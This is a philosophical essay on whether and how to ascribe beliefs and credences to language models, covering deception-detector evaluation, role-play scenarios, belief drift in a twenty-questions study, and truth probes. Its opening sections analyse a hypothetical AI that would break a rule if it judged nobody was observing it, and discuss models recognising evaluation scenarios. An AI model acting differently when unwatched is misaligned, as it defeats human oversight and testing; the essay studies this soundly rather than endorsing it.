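A dog that leaves a sausage on the table while its owner is in the room almost certainly wants the sausage, so it probably expects the owner to notice. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that we know roughly what drives animals: feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating. We are much less sure what drives a language model has, if it has any. One possible drive is to reduce the errors that training penalises. But evolution selected animals for spreading their genes, and they don't think about doing so. A model likewise may not pursue what its training rewarded.

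Suppose an artificial system could break a rule for a gain of 1, which it would keep only if nobody was observing it. If somebody was, it would lose 9. With a credence of p that somebody is observing, the expected gain is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p

which is negative when p is above 0.1. If the system refuses, it may think that the chance of being observed is more than 10 per cent. But it may instead dislike breaking the rule. If breaking it has a disutility of more than 1 in itself, the system will refuse even if it is certain that it is alone.

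Other choices could distinguish these explanations. The table compares a cautious system with a principled one. The cautious system doesn't mind breaking the rule but has a credence of 0.2 that somebody is observing. The principled system's credence is only 0.01, but it assigns a disutility of 2 to breaking the rule.

| Offer | Cautious system | Principled system |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 1 if unobserved, lose 9 if observed | 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0, so it refuses | 0.99 − 0.09 − 2 = −1.1, so it refuses |
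| The same gain, with no penalty | 0.8, so it accepts | 0.99 − 2 = −1.01, so it refuses |
| Write a harmless note, which costs 1 and is worth 8 if somebody is observing | 1.6 − 1 = 0.6, so it writes the note | 0.08 − 1 = −0.92, so it doesn't |

The note is especially useful because writing it breaks no rule, so an objection to rule-breaking can't affect the choice. Strong evidence that nobody is watching should also make the cautious system accept the original offer, while the principled one should still refuse.

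Each test has its own assumptions. The observer has to know what the note is worth to the system, which again depends on the system's goals. Removing the penalty may also make the system suspect a test, raising its credence that somebody is observing.

The system may also have neither reason for refusing, and training may simply have taught it to refuse whenever certain words appear. Smith and colleagues make a similar distinction between conditioned and complex deception. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, or it may be trying to make its owner believe that it needs the toilet. If it keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it, the first explanation is more likely. An observer could test a language model by describing the same offer in different words, and then by keeping the words the same but changing the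 facts about who is watching.

### Role-play and changed beliefs

Smith and colleagues examined scenarios that researchers use to catch models lying. In one, the model is told it is a secret service agent guarding classified documents after an incident that nobody else knows about, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. It may have believed that it was deceiving a president, but it was more likely writing fiction for a user who knew the facts.

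To check, Smith and colleagues showed models the instructions from several sets of such scenarios and asked whether the models were likely to see these instructions in real use. Larger, newer models mostly rated them much less plausible than instructions written by real users. When asked what job the writer most likely had, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often named AI safety researcher. A model in the rule-breaking experiment might therefore have a high credence that researchers are observing it, although asking a model whether instructions are realistic may prompt a doubt it didn't have before.

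Instructions can also seem to change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, it was very difficult to get it to admit otherwise. They didn't have this difficulty when they told it to pretend to be Qwen. A model playing a character like the secret agent nearly always gave its real identity once they told it that it could stop role-playing. They infer that telling Gemini it was Qwen changed its belief about which model it was. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, but an observer who had established Gemini's belief in an earlier conversation would have called it a lie.

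A model's written reasoning can help settle such cases. Smith and colleagues thought in 2025 that models could hardly carry out a complicated deception without writing out the plan, but they warned that written reasoning isn't always faithful and that later models might not need it. Researchers can also try to give a model a known belief by training it on invented documents that treat a falsehood as fact. They then have to check whether the model believes it, using the same methods as for any other belief.

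### Models, conversations and characters

The statement "Gemini believes that it is Qwen" also leaves unclear what holds the belief. It could be the trained model, the model as it runs in one conversation, or a character it adopts in that conversation. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.9 in half its conversations and 0.3 in the rest, and recommends an umbrella whenever the probability is above 0.5. If we ascribe the average of 0.6 to the model, we will expect it to recommend an umbrella every time. If we ascribe a separate credence to the model in each conversation, we will correctly expect the recommendation in only half of them. Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment favours using separate credences to predict a particular conversation.

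In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers argues that our conversational partner is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than the abstract model or a piece of hardware. He says this entity has "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether they are real beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* why the model and the hardware are unattractive candidates. The model is an abstract function that stays the same as conversations develop, and it behaves very differently in different conversations. One machine may handle many conversations at once, and a single conversation may move from a computer in New York to one in Texas.

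Chalmers holds that the same entity can continue when a conversation switches from one model to another, because the new model takes over the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin reply that much of what matters isn't in the transcript. As a model processes text, it stores internal results for each token and uses them to choose later tokens. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it". A representation of the word "rabbit" became active before Claude had written any of the line, and then guided the words leading up to "rabbit". A model that took over halfway through the line would have only the words so far, and might choose a different rhyme.

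A model's beliefs are also hard to judge because it can take on different characters. Researchers have found directions in models' internal activity that correspond to personality traits, and changing the activity along one of them changes how a model behaves on many unrelated topics. In one case, a long conversation about a model's own experience gradually moved it from its usual assistant role to a character that claims to be conscious. Beckmann and Butlin edited the model's stored activity for its own earlier turns in a conversation of this kind, leaving the text unchanged, and asked the model ten times who it was. It always called itself a "ghost in the machine" without the edit and a language model with it.

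They conclude that there are three serious candidates for the believer: the model running in one conversation, one character within one conversation, and one character across all the conversations in which the model adopts it. The choice between them affects whether a model counts as rational. Suppose that a model has a credence of 0.05 that it is conscious while it is the assistant, and 0.95 after it switches to another character, without having learned anything relevant. If there is one believer throughout, it has changed its mind for no good reason, but if each character is a separate believer, neither has changed its mind. An observer who only wants to make predictions can avoid the dispute by specifying both the conversation and the character, but one who wants to decide whether a system's beliefs are coherent has to choose between the candidates.

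### A choice that nobody wrote down

A belief that belongs to a conversation has to last from one turn to the next. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a version of twenty questions. The researchers gave a model ten numbers and told it to choose one secretly, and a second model asked yes-or-no questions to find out which. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which number it had chosen. The real game continued without this question, so it couldn't affect later answers.

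| Model | Turns on which the chosen number changed | Games with contradictory answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 38% | 81% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% |

Luo and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for these four models, so random choice of words doesn't explain the changes. When the models chose from ten named things instead of ten numbers, their choice changed on 11 to 38 per cent of turns. GPT-4o and Claude gave no contradictory answers in the number game, so someone who read only those answers would have had no reason to doubt that each model had a fixed number in mind.

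The model may never have chosen a number, although Luo and colleagues describe this as an internal belief that drifts. Someone who falsely claims to have picked a number can still answer questions consistently and, if pressed, name any number that fits. Another result suggests that the number a model named had little effect on its answers. When the researchers trained Qwen 2.5 14B to stay close to the number it first gave, it changed its number on 14 per cent of turns, down from 37, but still contradicted itself in every game. Other training reduced contradictions to 14 per cent of games, but the number still changed on 32 per cent of turns.

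The study is good evidence against ascribing a lasting private choice to these models, which date from 2024 and 2025, but much weaker evidence about their beliefs in general. A model can re-estimate the chance of rain from the same forecast, and training may have given it a steady tendency to give a certain answer. It can't recover a secret number in either way, and the models did better when the researchers included the chosen target in the conversation.

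### Looking inside the system

Researchers can examine a language model's internal activity far more closely than a person's. They can read every number in it, change any of them, and run the model again from the same starting point. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend looking for beliefs there instead of offering a model bets. They propose four standards for a belief-like representation, each of which an internal state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

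- **Accuracy.** On questions that the model should be able to answer, the representation should mostly match the truth. If it comes in degrees, a proper scoring rule should give it a good score.
- **Coherence.** It should roughly obey logic and probability, cover combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French", and stay the same when someone rewords a sentence.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading it should work on different subjects.
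- **Use.** The model should rely on it in deciding what to output.

The accuracy standard plays a role similar to that of charity in interpreting people. Herrmann and Levinstein note that Lewis's version of charity is closer to requiring reasonable beliefs than true ones, since Lewis would ascribe to a person the errors we would have made in that person's place. They prefer to require true beliefs because truth is easier to test and because true beliefs would help to explain a model's success.

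The main tool is a probe, a small separate program that uses some of a model's internal activity to predict whether a statement is true. High accuracy alone is weak evidence that a probe has found beliefs. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that were over 80 per cent accurate on a set of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after the probes had trained on some other negated sentences. The probes had apparently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

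Coherence alone isn't enough to identify what a model believes either. A representation of what most people in the West believe could be almost as coherent as a representation of what is true, and the two agree about nearly every fact researchers can test. They differ on disputed questions, where researchers would most like to know what a model believes but can't check the probe's output.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by altering the representation and seeing whether the output changes as it should, as Beckmann and Butlin did with the stored activity behind a character. If altering activity that seems to represent "it will rain" changes the model's choice of clothes, its travel advice and its bets, that activity has much of the role of a belief. This test would be more informative than observing further choices, because it could show which internal state the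 choices depend on.

Such a test could also help explain why the system refused to break a rule. If researchers had a reliable probe for whether the system represents somebody as observing it, a strong signal would support the explanation that it refused out of caution. They could then suppress that representation and see whether the system accepts the offer. Showing that the probe is reliable is difficult because it requires examples in which researchers already know what the system believes. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack clear enough examples of strategic deception to test a deception detector, and the same problem affects a probe for any belief that can't be checked independently.

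The probability a probe gives a statement may also differ from the model's own credence in it. Suppose a probe gives a statement a probability of 0.7 because 70 per cent of the training statements that produced similar activity were true. An observer who trusts the probe should have a credence of 0.7 in the statement, but the model may simply represent it as true and be wrong about 30 per cent of statements like it. Keeling and Street make the related point that information about truth inside a model need not take the form of degrees of confidence, or even of belief. To show that the model has a credence of 0.7, researchers would need to find a quantity that varies with the evidence and has a graded effect on the model's decisions.

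A model's ability to adopt different characters also makes its beliefs harder to judge. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction in internal activity that marks claims as true or false depends on the character the model has adopted. A probe that works on the usual assistant might therefore reveal what the current character treats as true.

### The case for ascribing beliefs

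The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman approach the question as interpretationists. In the formulation that Smolin and Wilder quote, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions "sufficiently well". On this view, Keeling and Street ask for too much by requiring a mechanism that links credences to answers. If the hypothesis that a model has a credence of 0.15 in kidney disease predicts its reports, screening decisions and bets well enough, and no simpler account does as well, the model has roughly that credence. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also argue that language models really have mental states because explaining their behaviour in these terms is useful.

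Interpretationists have also proposed a way to handle unknown goals. Goldstein and Lederman propose that language models in conversation generally want to be helpful, honest and harmless, because developers train them to be, and that they also have whatever goals the user's instructions give them. In ordinary use, this assumption helps an observer infer a model's beliefs, much as knowing that the dog is hungry helps an observer infer the dog's. If a traveller asks a model for the next train to Leeds and it answers 9.15, the natural explanation is that it wants to help and believes that the train leaves at 9.15. The proposal is less useful when an observer suspects that a model has other goals, as in the rule-breaking example. Beckmann and Butlin add that the proposal predicts behaviour poorly once a model has drifted into a character with different values.

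The case can draw on more than behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both internal representations and dispositions to act, and argue that language models satisfy key conditions from several philosophical theories of representation. This makes the comparison with Block's look-up table less damaging, since the table contains nothing that represents the weather and guides a range of decisions about it.

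The interpretationist case is strong for ordinary questions, where a model has plausible goals and its answers agree across many tests. But interpretationism doesn't remove the practical difficulties. Smith and colleagues ascribe beliefs according to how well those beliefs predict behaviour, and still find it hard to say what a model believes when it might be lying, playing a part or responding to a trigger. In such cases, several interpretations predict the available behaviour about equally well.

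Ascribing credences to a system doesn't imply that it is conscious. Someone can ascribe to a model a credence of 0.7 in rain without thinking that it feels fairly sure, or that it feels anything. Keeling and Street point out that one can consider the right computations enough for a credence but not for experience. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends the everyday practice of ascribing knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models, so long as we understand these states in undemanding terms, but recommends more caution about consciousness. Ramsey had already separated credence from feeling in people.
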